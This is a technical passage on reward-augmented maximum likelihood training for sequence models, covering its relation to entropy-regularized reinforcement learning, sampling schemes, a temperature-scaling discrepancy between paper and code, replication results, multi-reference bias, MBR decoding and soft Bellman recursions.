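q(y | y*; τ) = exp( r(y, y*)/τ ) / Z(y*, τ)

with a uniform base over all outputs up to some maximum length. In the experiments, the reward was minus the number of edits that turn y* into y. The reference output therefore has the highest reward, 0, and each further edit divides an output's probability by exp(1/τ).

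For one training pair, the loss is

L_RAML = −Σ_y q(y | y*; τ) log p(y | x)

and its gradient is −E_q[∇log p(y | x)]. To estimate the gradient, one draws an output from q and takes an ordinary maximum likelihood step as if that output were the reference. The reward never multiplies the gradient. It only affects which outputs the model trains on. At τ = 0 the sample is always y*, and RAML becomes ordinary maximum likelihood.

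Because q doesn't depend on the model, a separate process can edit the training data while the model trains. The policy gradient and scheduled sampling require generating text from the model, which Norouzi and colleagues estimate can double the time to compute each gradient. Training on edited outputs may also reduce exposure bias, since the model trains on continuing from mistakes.

### One optimum, two divergences

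Entropy-regularized reward maximization minimizes

L_RL = −E_p[r(y, y*)] − τH(p)

With a uniform base, the identity between penalized reward and reverse KL gives KL(p‖q) = L_RL/τ + log Z. For RAML, KL(q‖p) = L_RAML − H(q). Neither log Z nor H(q) depends on the model p, so RL minimizes KL(p‖q) and RAML minimizes KL(q‖p), and both have their optimum at p = q.

Norouzi and colleagues compare RAML's gradient with a policy gradient, which they write as −E_p[ r(y, y*) ∇log p(y | x) ]. This formula omits the gradient of the entropy term. Including it would replace the reward r(y, y*) with r(y, y*) − τ log p(y | x). Cao and Xu (2020) repeat the shorter formula in *Better Long-Range Dependency By Bootstrapping A Mutual Information Regularizer*. When p = q, the full gradient is zero, but the shorter formula's is generally not, and following it would push the model past q until all the probability was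 on y*. The omission doesn't affect RAML's own gradient or its experiments, which compare RAML only with maximum likelihood.

### The gap between the two objectives

Norouzi and colleagues also worked out how much the two divergences differ. Write the target as a softmax of r/τ and the model as a softmax of s/τ, where s(y) is the model's unnormalized score for y multiplied by τ. Then

KL(p‖q) − KL(q‖p) = ( Var_a[ s(y) − r(y) ] − Var_b[ s(y) − r(y) ] ) / 4τ²

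Each of the two variances is computed under a distribution between the model and the target, formed by mixing s and r before applying the softmax. Distribution a lies in the half nearer the model, and b in the half nearer the target.

The proof uses the convex function F(s) = τ log Σ_y exp( s(y)/τ ). Up to a factor of τ, each KL divergence is the height of F above one of its tangents. For forward KL, the tangent touches F at r and the height is measured at s. For reverse KL, the tangent touches at s and the height is measured at r. Applying Taylor's theorem around r and around s gives two expressions for F at their midpoint. Setting these equal leaves an equation relating the divergences to the second-order terms. The second derivative of F along the line from r to s is a variance of s − r divided by τ, which gives the formula.

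Suppose there are two possible outputs, and the target gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the model gives each 0.5. The reverse KL is 0.51 and the forward KL is 0.37. The reverse KL is larger because the model is more spread out than the target, so s − r varies more on the model's side. As the model approaches the target, distributions a and b approach each other, and the gap between the two divergences shrinks faster than the divergences themselves. Norouzi and colleagues therefore call the two objectives approximately equivalent near the optimal solution.

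They add that the gap shrinks with stronger regularization, because of the division by τ². This holds if s − r stays fixed. But s is τ times the model's raw scores, so for a given model s grows with τ, and the gap need not vanish.

In principle, the formula would let a developer compute the regularized expected reward and its gradient while sampling only from distributions more concentrated than the model. Norouzi and colleagues suggested this as future research, but they left the variance terms out of training, so the models in their experiments minimized forward KL alone. One obstacle to using the formula is that Taylor's theorem guarantees that suitable distributions a and b exist but does not identify them.

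### Earlier objectives of the same kind

Norouzi and colleagues credit an unpublished 2011 manuscript by Volkovs, Larochelle and Zemel, *Loss-Sensitive Training of Probabilistic Conditional Random Fields*, with an earlier objective that is similar to RAML's but derived differently. A conditional random field scores each whole output and normalizes the scores over all outputs. Volkovs and his co-authors reported large gains on ranking problems, but they didn't connect the objective to entropy-regularized reinforcement learning or apply it to neural sequence models.

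Softmax-margin training, which Gimpel and Smith introduced in 2010, also puts a task's costs inside an exponential. If S(y) is the model's score for y, and c(y) is the cost of producing y instead of y*, its loss is

−S(y*) + log Σ_y exp( S(y) + c(y) )

Without c, this is ordinary maximum likelihood. Comparing the gradients shows where each method uses the reward or cost:

| Method | Raises the scores of | Lowers the scores of |
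|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | The reference output | Outputs in proportion to p |
| Softmax-margin | The reference output | Outputs in proportion to p(y) exp( c(y) ) |
| RAML | Outputs in proportion to q | Outputs in proportion to p |

Softmax-margin penalizes outputs most heavily when they are both probable and low-reward, while RAML gives partial credit to outputs that are nearly right. Softmax-margin is also harder to compute. In a model that writes one token at a time, the softmax at each step handles the last column for maximum likelihood and RAML. The reweighted distribution in softmax-margin covers whole outputs, so each training step needs search or sampling. Norouzi and colleagues knew of no successful use of large-margin methods, the family that includes softmax-margin, for neural sequence models.

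### How to sample from the target

The set of outputs is too large to list, but an edit-based reward takes only a few distinct values. One can count the outputs at each distance e from the reference, multiply each count by exp(−e/τ), and normalize to get a distribution over distances. The sampler draws a distance from this distribution and then picks a random output at that distance.

The simplest case is Hamming distance, which allows only substitutions. If the reference has m tokens and the vocabulary has v, the number of outputs at distance e is C(m, e)(v − 1)^e, where C(m, e) is the number of ways to choose e positions out of m. With v = 3, m = 2 and τ = 1, one output is at distance 0, four are at distance 1 and four are at distance 2, with total weights of 1, 1.47 and 0.54. The reference is the most probable single output, with probability 0.33, but a sample is more likely to contain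 exactly one error (0.49).

The exponentiated Hamming reward is a product over positions, so every position is independent. The sampler keeps each token with probability

1 / ( 1 + (v − 1) exp(−1/τ) )

and otherwise replaces it with any other token, all equally likely. With 10,000 words and τ = 1, this keeps about one token in 3,700. Keeping 90% of the tokens requires (v − 1) exp(−1/τ) to be 1/9, and therefore τ ≈ 0.088. Even then, a 20-word sentence stays intact only 12% of the time, and raising τ to 0.15 reduces the share of tokens kept to 7%.

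The useful range is narrow because the base distribution is uniform. It includes 9,999 wrong words for every correct one, and the reward has to outweigh all of them together.

For edit distance, which also allows insertions and deletions, Norouzi and colleagues use an approximate count:

c(e, m) = Σ_s C(m, s) C(m + e − 2s, e − s) v^e

Here s is the number of substitutions and e − s is the number of insertions. A deletion counts as a substitution with an empty token. The formula ignores special cases such as repeated words, but the paper treats it as reliable enough for sampling.

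### The temperature scale in the paper and in the code

The published formula doesn't match the edit distributions that Norouzi and colleagues report. They plotted the number of edits for a sequence of 20 phones, or speech sounds, drawn from a set of 61. They report that more than 60% of the sequences stay unchanged at τ = 0.6, while at τ = 0.9 nearly all change and each number of edits from 5 to 9 has a probability above 0.1.

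The formula gives 41 × 61 = 2,501 outputs one edit away. At τ = 0.6, each has 0.189 times the weight of the intact sequence, so together they outweigh it 472 to 1. These outputs alone make an intact sequence rarer than 1 in 400, and including those two edits away makes it rarer than 1 in 100,000.

A short program that the paper's first author published on GitHub, as norouzi, resolves the discrepancy for this plot. It computes the distribution of edits for a sequence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 60, and multiplies the weight of an output with e edits by an additional factor of v^(−e/τ). With this factor, 60.5% of sequences stay intact at τ = 0.6. At τ = 0.9, only the edit counts from 5 to 9 have a probability above 0.1.

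A sampler for Hamming distance, also by norouzi, has the same kind of factor, with v − 1 in place of v, but its comments describe the target without that factor. Another public implementation, *raml_distributions.py*, credits the first program and uses the same scaling for both distances.

The extra factor only rescales the temperature. The penalty per edit is now 1 + ln v instead of 1, so the target is still an exponentiated-reward target, with an effective temperature of τ/(1 + ln v). For 60 phones, a temperature of 0.9 in the code corresponds to 0.18 in the formula. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, keeping 90% of the tokens takes a temperature of 0.088 in the formula, or about 0.90 in the code. At τ = 1 in the code, the vocabulary size cancels out of the Hamming sampler, which keeps 73% of tokens whether there are 61 phones or 80,000 words.

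Norouzi doesn't state in either program whether the training runs used this factor, but they probably did. The translation experiment had a vocabulary of 80,000 words and worked best at a temperature of 0.85. At those settings, the sampler keeps 96% of words with the factor but would keep only about one in 25,000 without it, leaving almost nothing to learn from. Anyone who implements the formula as printed and copies the published temperatures would therefore train on nearly random text.

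### Speech recognition

The first experiment used TIMIT, a set of recordings in which speakers of several American dialects each read ten sentences. The model was a recurrent network with attention, which lets it focus on different parts of the recording as it outputs each phone. Norouzi and colleagues altered only the phone sequences the network trained on, by inserting, deleting and substituting phones. They trained four models with different random seeds at each of nine temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0.

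The scores are phone error rates, meaning the number of edits needed to correct the model's output, as a percentage of the correct sequence's length. The second column gives the average number of edits to a 20-phone sequence, calculated with the scaling in the code.

| Training | Average edits | Development error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 20.87 | 22.18 |
| RAML, τ = 0.60 | 0.5 | 19.92 | 21.65 |
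| RAML, τ = 0.75 | 2.6 | 18.44 | 20.15 |
| RAML, τ = 0.90 | 7.6 | 18.00 | 19.89 |
| RAML, τ = 1.00 | 13.8 | 18.78 | 20.41 |

The test error fell by 2.29 points, or about a tenth, at τ = 0.9. This drop is well beyond the variation between runs, since the worst of the four RAML models had an error of about 20.6 and the best maximum likelihood model about 21.8. A temperature of 0.9 also gave the lowest error on the development set, so the choice didn't depend on the test data. The exact optimum is less certain, because every temperature from 0.80 to 0.95 gave a test error between 19.89 and 20.12.

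The amount of editing at the best temperature surprised Norouzi and colleagues. With the scaling in the code, only about one 20-phone sequence in 2,900 stays unedited, and a typical sample has seven or eight edits. Training can still work because the errors are random and spread over many phones, while the correct phone appears repeatedly. The reward itself may not matter, though, since random noise in the training data can also improve a model.

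### Translation

In the second experiment, Norouzi and colleagues trained English–French translation models on 36 million sentence pairs from WMT'14, a public translation competition, and tested them on 3,003 pairs. To keep sampling simple, they used Hamming distance and drew one edited translation per sentence at each step. Because BLEU fluctuates during training, they averaged about 70 evaluations from the fifth pass through the data and also reported the highest score.

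| Training | Words kept, with the code's scaling | Average BLEU | Best BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 100% | 36.50 | 36.87 |
| RAML, τ = 0.75 | 99.4% | 36.62 | 36.91 |
| RAML, τ = 0.80 | 98.3% | 36.80 | 37.11 |
| RAML, τ = 0.85 | 96.0% | 36.91 | 37.23 |
| RAML, τ = 0.90 | 91.4% | 36.69 | 37.07 |
| RAML, τ = 0.95 | 83.8% | 36.57 | 36.94 |

As in speech recognition, the scores improve as the temperature rises, up to a point, and then get worse. But the gain is only 0.41 BLEU. The best setting edits about one word in 25, much less than in speech recognition, so a 25-word sentence would stay intact 36% of the time.

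This evidence is weaker than the speech result. The 70 evaluations come from successive stages of training, so they don't measure how much separate runs differ. The comparison of temperatures also uses the test set, which slightly favours the best one. But all five temperatures beat the baseline on both measures, and the scores rise and fall smoothly.

The "words kept" column is also evidence that the translation runs used the code's scaling. Under the printed formula, raising τ from 0.75 to 0.95 would only change the share of words kept from about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 28,000, and it would be hard to explain why BLEU depended on temperature.

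### A replication, and rewards that are harder to sample

*Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood to Improve Neural Machine Translation Training* (Pal, 2017), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, tested the method on German–English translation. Maximum likelihood scored 28.92 BLEU. Minimum risk training, which maximizes the average sentence-level BLEU of samples from the model, scored 29.26. The best RAML model, which used Hamming distance and τ = 0.95, scored 29.99.

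This gain of 1.07 points, which Pal emphasizes, came from the best of 24 combinations of reward, temperature and number of samples. Of these, 21 beat the baseline, and their average was 29.33. The average gain of 0.41 is a fairer estimate, and happens to equal the gain in average BLEU that Norouzi and colleagues found. It is also close to the gain from minimum risk training, so the thesis is stronger evidence that RAML improves on maximum likelihood than that it improves on training on the reward directly.

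Pal also tried BLEU itself as the reward. There is no simple way to count the translations with a given BLEU score, so he followed a suggestion by Norouzi and colleagues to sample by Hamming distance and correct the difference with importance weights. For a sample with e substitutions, the weight is

exp( BLEU/τ ) / exp( −e/τ ) = exp( (BLEU + e)/τ )

The best model with this reward scored 29.65, below the best model with Hamming distance. Pal suggests that using more than two or three samples per sentence might help.

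A different problem with the formula is that it tends to give more weight to the more damaged translation. Each additional error raises e by 1 but can't lower sentence BLEU by more than 1, because BLEU lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.85, a sample with one error and a BLEU of 0.8 has a weight of 8.3, while a sample with three errors and a BLEU of 0.5 has a weight of 61.

The weights are correct for this target, but the target itself is poor. At this temperature, a perfect translation is only 3.2 times as probable as a string with a BLEU of 0, and there are vastly more such strings. Drawing more samples would only approximate the same target better. A BLEU reward on a uniform base needs a much lower temperature. For a 25-word sentence and Pal's vocabulary of 90,000, τ would have to be around 0.0035 for a perfect translation to be more probable than all other strings combined.

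Cao and Xu used importance weights with a learned reward. They wanted a language model to capture how consecutive sentences relate, so they trained a small classifier to distinguish the true next sentence from a random one. The reward of a candidate sentence was its classifier score minus that of the true next sentence.

They drew candidate sentences from the same text, choosing the true next sentence with probability 0.3, the one after it with probability 0.21, and so on. They then weighted each candidate by its probability under the target divided by its probability of being chosen. The classifier shares the language model's internal features, so the target changes during training, but the rule for choosing candidates stays fixed.

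On the Penn Treebank, a standard set of newspaper text, perplexity fell from 55.97 to 55.02 when the classifier served only as an additional training task, and to 54.65 when RAML was added. On a set of Wikipedia articles, it fell from 63.33 to 61.67 and then 61.37. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the classifier. Cao and Xu acknowledge that their candidates cover only a small part of the target, which biases the gradient. But because every candidate is a real sentence, the reward doesn't have to outweigh a huge number of meaningless strings. They set the temperature to 1 without tuning it.

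## What does reward-augmented training learn when an input has several good outputs?

Most sentences have more than one good translation, and a picture can have many good captions. A RAML model predicts outputs from the input x, but the target q(y | y*; τ) depends on one reference y*. If the training data pair the same input with two references, the model has two targets and can't match both. In *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) worked out what the model learns in that case and how it compares with the best possible answer.

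### The best answer and the learned distribution

Let P(Y | x) be the true distribution of references for an input, such as the translations that different translators would write. The best single answer is the one with the highest average reward over these references:

h*(x) = argmax_y E_P[ r(y, Y) | x ]

This is the Bayes decision rule. If the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the rule picks the most probable reference. Given enough data, maximum likelihood learns P, so the trained model's most probable output is the best answer under the exact-match reward, but it may not be the best under other rewards.

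Ma and colleagues define a target whose most probable output is always the best answer. They call it the softmax Q-distribution:

Q(y | x) = exp( E_P[r(y, Y) | x]/τ ) / Σ_y′ exp( E_P[r(y′, Y) | x]/τ )

This is an exponentiated-reward target with a uniform base and the expected reward as its reward. RAML converges to something else. The distribution with the lowest average forward KL from several targets is the average of those targets, so with enough data a RAML model approaches

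Q′(y | x) = E_P[ exp( r(y, Y)/τ ) / Z(Y, τ) | x ]

Q averages the rewards inside the exponential, and Q′ averages outside it. More data brings the model closer to Q′ rather than Q, so the difference is a bias, not an estimation error. Because the exponential curves upwards, Q′ generally overvalues outputs that match some references perfectly and others not at all, compared with outputs that match all of them fairly well.

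This also limits the claim by Norouzi and colleagues that RAML and entropy-regularized reinforcement learning have the same optimum. Their equations support it when each input has one reference. With several references, the reinforcement learning objective sums the rewards before exponentiating, so its optimum is Q, calculated from the references in the data. RAML's optimum is still the average of the separate targets.

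### A worked example

Suppose an input has only three possible outputs, and translators would write A with probability 0.4 and B and C with probability 0.3 each. An output that matches the reference exactly earns a reward of 1. B and C are similar, so each earns 0.8 when the other is the reference. A shares nothing with B or C, so the reward between A and either of them is 0.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
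| Expected reward | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| RAML, τ = 0.2 | 0.398 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| RAML, τ = 1 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.334 |
| Softmax Q-distribution, τ = 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| Softmax Q-distribution, τ = 1 | 0.303 | 0.349 | 0.349 |

B and C are the best answers, but maximum likelihood and RAML at τ = 0.2 both pick A. At that temperature, the target for reference B gives C a probability of 0.27, and the target for reference C gives B the same amount. These shifts cancel out, so neither B nor C gains on A. RAML picks B or C only above a temperature of about 0.92, where the target for reference A is flat enough to put much of its probability on other outputs. The softmax Q-distribution picks B or C at every temperature, because the exponential preserves the order of the expected rewards.

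### Two bounds on the error

Ma and colleagues prove two bounds on how far Q′ is from Q. One assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R:

KL(Q‖Q′) ≤ 2R/τ

The bound holds because, with N possible outputs, both distributions give every output a probability between exp(−R/τ)/N and exp(R/τ)/N. The log of their ratio is therefore at most 2R/τ, and so is its average.

The bound is very loose. In the example it equals 10 at τ = 0.2 and 2 at τ = 1, while the actual divergences are 0.09 and 0.002. But it still implies that the bias disappears as the temperature rises. When τ is large, exp(r/τ) is close to the straight line 1 + r/τ, and averaging rewards before applying a straight-line function gives the same result as averaging after.

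A high temperature also flattens the target. At τ = 100, B is ahead of A by only about 0.0005 in both distributions. The preference for the better answer shrinks in proportion to 1/τ and the bias in proportion to 1/τ², so an intermediate temperature can remove most of the bias and keep a usable preference. This is easy with three outputs, but with a uniform base over all strings, a temperature that high would produce almost random text.

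The other bound covers the limit as τ goes to 0, and needs much stronger assumptions. For any reference, every other output must earn at least γR less than an exact match, for some γ between 0 and 1. Each input must also have one central reference y* around which the others concentrate, so that for every t from 0 up to 1,

P( r(y*, y*) − r(Y, y*) ≥ tR | x ) ≤ exp( −c·t²/(1 − t)² )

where c is a constant. With b = γ²/(1 − γ)², the probability that a reference differs from y* is then at most exp(−cb), and the proof gives

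KL(Q‖Q′) ≤ 1/( exp(cb) − 1 ) as τ → 0

Ma and colleagues print the bound as 1/(1 + exp(cb)) because of a sign error in the last line of the proof. The printed and correct bounds are nearly equal when cb is large.

This theorem seems to have limited use. As τ goes to 0, RAML becomes maximum likelihood and Q′ becomes the distribution of references, while Q puts all its probability on the best answer. Q′ and Q can then be close only if one reference has nearly all the probability. The proof also needs exp(−cb) to be below γ/(1 + γ), which is less than one half, so y* must have more than half the probability. That makes y* the best answer, and maximum likelihood already picks it. In the example, where no reference has more than half the probability, the divergence tends to 0.51.

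Translation is probably far from meeting the assumption. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found that a model's most likely translations together have so little probability that the top one is "essentially arbitrary".

### A test with four classes

To check the theory, Ma and colleagues made artificial data with four classes, one for each corner of a square. They drew a million random points in the square and ten labels for each, with nearer corners more likely. The reward for a correct prediction was about 7.4, 5.0, 3.3 or 3.0, depending on the class, and the reward for a wrong one was zero. The best rule therefore predicts the class with the highest reward even at some points closer to another corner.

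At temperature τ = 0.5, a small network trained on the softmax Q-distribution divided the square much as the best rule does, while the RAML network divided it like maximum likelihood. RAML improved as the temperature rose, and at its best temperature, τ = 2.4, its decisions were comparable to those of the softmax Q-distribution network at its best, τ = 1.1. At τ = 10,000, neither network learned a reasonable rule.

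The RAML formula explains this. At τ = 0.5, the target gives the label in the data a probability above 0.99 whatever its class, so the rewards hardly matter. At τ = 2.4, it gives that label a probability of 0.88 if it belongs to the most valuable class but only 0.54 if it belongs to the least valuable, which shifts the decisions towards valuable classes.

### Captions with several references

The more realistic test was image captioning on MSCOCO, a set of 123,000 images with at least five human captions each. The reward for a caption was the average of its BLEU scores against each reference. The sum over all captions can't be computed exactly for either target, so Ma and colleagues used a few hundred candidates per image, made by replacing one to three consecutive words of a reference with random ones. They trained both methods at eight temperatures from 0.80 to 1.15.

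| Training | Reward, average of eight | Reward, best | BLEU, average of eight | BLEU, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (one model) | 10.71 | 10.71 | 26.91 | 26.91 |
| RAML | 10.81 | 10.88 | 27.21 | 27.62 |
| Softmax Q-distribution | 10.80 | 10.91 | 27.05 | 27.54 |

The corrected method was no better than RAML. It had the higher reward at only three of the eight temperatures, even though it should have improved reward. Ma and colleagues suggest that the captions of an image differ too much for any "consensus" caption to agree with all of them. In a sample of 300 images, two human captions of the same image had an average BLEU of 10.09 with each other, slightly less than the models' captions scored.

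The temperatures may be an equally good explanation. Temperatures near 1 make the target very flat, as in Pal's experiments with BLEU as the reward, and a flat target is almost the same whether the average is inside or outside the exponential. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the bias matters at lower temperatures.

### Tagging, parsing and translation

Ma and colleagues also compared RAML with maximum likelihood on three language tasks: finding names in news text, parsing English sentences, and translating German into English. The reward was the number of correct tags for name finding and the number of words with the correct parent for parsing. Both are sums over words, so dynamic programming could compute the RAML objective exactly, without sampling. Translation used sentence-level BLEU and random word replacements, as in captioning.

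| Task and best temperature | Training reward, maximum likelihood | Training reward, RAML | Exact match, maximum likelihood | Exact match, RAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, τ = 0.2 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| Parsing, τ = 0.3 | 90.7 | 91.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 |
| Translation, τ = 0.4 | 29.15 | 29.80 | 3.79 | 3.35 |

RAML improved the reward in all three tasks. It also raised the usual evaluation scores, from 84.9 to 86.0 F1 for names and from 27.66 to 28.77 BLEU for translation over the whole test set. Temperature mattered a good deal. For names, F1 was slightly below the baseline at τ = 0.3 and fell to 82.1 at τ = 0.9, but in translation RAML beat maximum likelihood at nine of the ten temperatures.

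The number of outputs that match the reference exactly fell by about 12 of 2,416 sentences in parsing and 30 of 6,750 in translation, but rose by about 48 of 3,684 for names. Ma and colleagues take the drops as support for their theory, since exact match is the reward for which maximum likelihood is the right method. The support is weak because the drops are small and exact match rose for names.

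These tasks couldn't test the correction itself. Estimating an expected reward requires several references per input, but each input occurs only once in the data, so the softmax Q-distribution calculated from the data is identical to RAML's target. The bias can still be present, because a network generalizes across similar inputs with different references and so learns something like an average of their targets.

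In translation experiments, sampling by Hamming distance and correcting to BLEU with importance weights reached 28.61 BLEU at its best temperature, and using Hamming distance as the reward reached 28.39. Pal found the opposite order, so it is unclear which reward is better. Ma and colleagues also report that, after corresponding with Norouzi and colleagues, they rescaled the temperature as in the RAML Hamming sampler, which is good evidence that the original translation runs did so too.

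### Averaging at prediction time

One can also leave the training unchanged and change how the output is chosen. *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne, 2004) used this approach, which Ma and colleagues name as another way to reach the Bayes decision rule. In its current form, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding samples candidates from a trained model, scores each by its average reward with the other samples as references, and outputs the one with the highest score. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes the result as lying near the centre of the samples.

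MBR decoding doesn't exponentiate the reward, so it avoids RAML's bias. In the example, an ideal maximum likelihood model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and MBR decoding picks B or C. Eikema and Aziz argue on similar grounds that researchers had blamed maximum likelihood training for faults that come from searching for the single most probable translation.

The model still has to be accurate. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss in expected reward by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many. The second depends on the distance between the model's distribution and the human one, and more samples don't reduce it. The proof assumes that the reward is an inner product of sentence embeddings, which isn't true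 of several leading translation scores.

The main drawback of MBR decoding is the computation it requires, since 32 candidates need 1,024 comparisons for every input. Some recent work therefore moves the averaging back into training. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) trained language models on their own MBR-decoded outputs. The trained models generally did as well without MBR decoding as the original models had done with it.

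In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) use a policy gradient instead. They sample a group of outputs and reward each one for its average similarity to the group. For translation from English into three languages, this raised the average COMET, a learned quality score, from 0.616 to 0.719. A variant reached 0.748, and MBR decoding with the original models scored 0.711. They trained on a different score, BLEURT, so the gain isn't limited to the score they optimized.

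This reward takes the average first, as the Bayes decision rule requires, and needs no references. But if a model always gave the same output, its samples would agree perfectly even if that output was bad. The method therefore depends on starting from a model whose samples already centre on good answers. In summarization, the two smallest models tested got clearly worse.

Expected reward can also be the wrong goal. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025) give an example in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* of a support assistant told to send a customer either steps for fixing a router or a draft email requesting a replacement. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chose a reply that mixed the two, because it resembled both groups of samples. They also built 3,000 sets of candidate replies that differed in purpose, emotion or format. Standard MBR decoding picked the best reply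 within a group in only 36% or 48% of cases, depending on the similarity score.

For translation models that produce all words at once, *One Reference Is Not Enough* (2022) avoids such mixtures by using the highest reward over the references instead of the average. In the worked example, A, B and C would then each earn 1, and the model could learn to produce whichever it already gave the highest probability.

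## How does maximum-entropy reinforcement learning set a target for each token?

RAML's target gives a probability to each whole output, but a sequence model chooses one token at a time. If a sampled translation has a low reward, the target doesn't indicate which word caused it. A more detailed target would give a probability to every possible next token after every prefix. To agree with RAML's target, the probabilities of the tokens in an output would have to multiply to the probability of the whole output.

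Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning provides a target for each token. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and training maximizes the total reward. The maximum-entropy version adds τ times the entropy of each choice to that total. For text, the state is the prefix written so far and the action is the next token. The entropies of the choices add up, on average, to the entropy of the whole output, so the objective is again E_p[r] + τH(p).

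### The soft value of a prefix

Under an exponentiated-reward target with a uniform base, every output has a weight of exp(r(y)/τ). The soft value of a prefix h adds up the weights of all outputs that begin with h and converts the sum back to the scale of rewards:

V(h) = τ log Σ_{y begins with h} exp( r(y)/τ )

The target probability of the next token w is the share of this weight that belongs to outputs beginning with hw:

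q(w | h) = exp( ( V(hw) − V(h) )/τ )

Every continuation of h has exactly one next token, so the sum splits by token:

V(h) = τ log Σ_w exp( V(hw)/τ ),  with V(y) = r(y) for a finished output

This is the soft Bellman recursion for text. The ordinary Bellman recursion takes a maximum over w instead, and the soft version approaches it as τ goes to 0. Multiplying the token probabilities of an output cancels the intermediate soft values and leaves exp( (r(y) − V(∅))/τ ), where ∅ is the empty prefix. Since V(∅) is τ log Z, this is the whole-output target.

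An agent can receive a reward at every step. The recursion then uses an action value Q(h, w), which is the immediate reward for w plus the soft value of the next state. Text usually gets one score at the end, but one can split that score into increments by rewarding each token with the change in score it causes. The target stays the same because the increments add up to the final score, apart from a constant.

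Using a base distribution p₀ multiplies each term in the sum by p₀(w | h), so the recursion averages over tokens instead of summing over them as the uniform version does. Both versions can be calculated exactly only for very small problems.

### A two-token example

Suppose outputs consist of two tokens, each a or b. The rewards are 1 for aa, 0 for ab, and 0.6 for both ba and bb. At τ = 0.5, the weights are 7.39 for aa, 1 for ab, and 3.32 each for ba and bb. Outputs beginning with a have a total weight of 8.39 and those beginning with b have 6.64, so the target probability for a as the first token is 8.39 / (8.39 + 6.64) = 0.56.

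| | τ = 0.5 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value after a | 1.06 | 1.95 |
| Soft value after b | 0.95 | 1.99 |
| Probability that the first token is a | 0.558 | 0.495 |
| Probability of a second a after a | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Probability of a after b | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At τ = 2, the target slightly favours b, although the best output starts with a, because both continuations of b are decent and one continuation of a is worthless. Below a temperature of about 1.2, the target favours a. At very low temperatures the preference depends only on each token's best continuation (1 for a, 0.6 for b), and at very high temperatures it depends on the average (0.5 for a, 0.6 for b).

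A soft value equals the expected reward under the target plus τ times the entropy of what follows, so it can exceed every reward that is still available, as 1.06 does here. After a, the two parts are 0.88 and 0.18. After b, they are 0.60 and 0.35, so the higher entropy after b offsets much of the gap in expected reward.

### How control theory reached the same recursion

The recursion comes from research on controlling physical systems and predicting people's decisions. Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, considered a system that moves randomly between states. A controller can change the transition probabilities, at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled ones. Each state i also has a cost c(i) of its own. If v(j) is the lowest expected total cost from state j onwards, the best transition probabilities are

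p*(j | i) ∝ p(j | i) exp( −v(j) )

This is an exponentiated-reward target with the uncontrolled system as the base and a temperature of 1. Setting z(i) = exp(−v(i)) turns the Bellman recursion into

z(i) = exp( −c(i) ) Σ_j p(j | i) z(j)

The equation is linear in the unknowns z, with no maximum or minimum, so standard linear algebra can solve it. Todorov also used it to learn from observed transitions. This was as fast as Q-learning, the usual method for learning action values, on a small grid of states and clearly faster on a larger one.

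Todorov's controller can set the probability of every next state directly. Most physical systems don't allow this, but text generation does, because the token the model picks fully determines the next prefix. According to Levine, the KL control of Kappen, Gómez and Opper has the same underlying framework and objective. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) extends the approach from KL to Rényi divergences, which include KL as a special case.

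Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred rewards from data on how people drive. Many policies can reproduce the averages in such data, and the maximum-entropy principle selects the one that assumes the least beyond them. This early version didn't properly handle environments with random outcomes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by letting each action depend only on the states seen so far. They proved that the resulting policy follows a recursion that averages over the possible next states and takes a softened maximum. Replacing the softened maximum with an ordinary one gives value iteration, a standard planning algorithm.

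Levine's 2018 tutorial brought these approaches together by adding a yes-or-no variable to each step. The variable is "yes", meaning the step is optimal, with probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward. This requires that no reward be positive, but subtracting the highest reward from every reward ensures this without changing the target. Given that every step is optimal, the probability of a sequence of states and actions is proportional to its probability in the environment times the exponential of its total reward. The soft value of a state is, up to a constant, the log probability that all remaining steps are optimal. One can compute it by working backwards from the end, much as in a hidden Markov model.

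### Reweighting and then fitting

An older line of work alternates between building a target and fitting the model to it. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied a procedure Hinton had proposed in 1989 for problems with a single decision. They showed conditions under which it is guaranteed to increase average reward, even when it changes the parameters a lot. They proved this by mapping the procedure to a form of EM, the algorithm behind posterior regularization.

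Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and treat r(y) as the probability that output y succeeds. The expected reward is then the overall probability of success, with y as a hidden variable. The E-step computes the probability of each output given success, q(y) = p(y) r(y) / E_p[r], and the M-step fits the model to q by maximum likelihood. If A and B have rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the target gives A a probability of 2/3. Fitting this target exactly raises the expected reward from 0.60 to 0.67, and another round raises it to 0.72.

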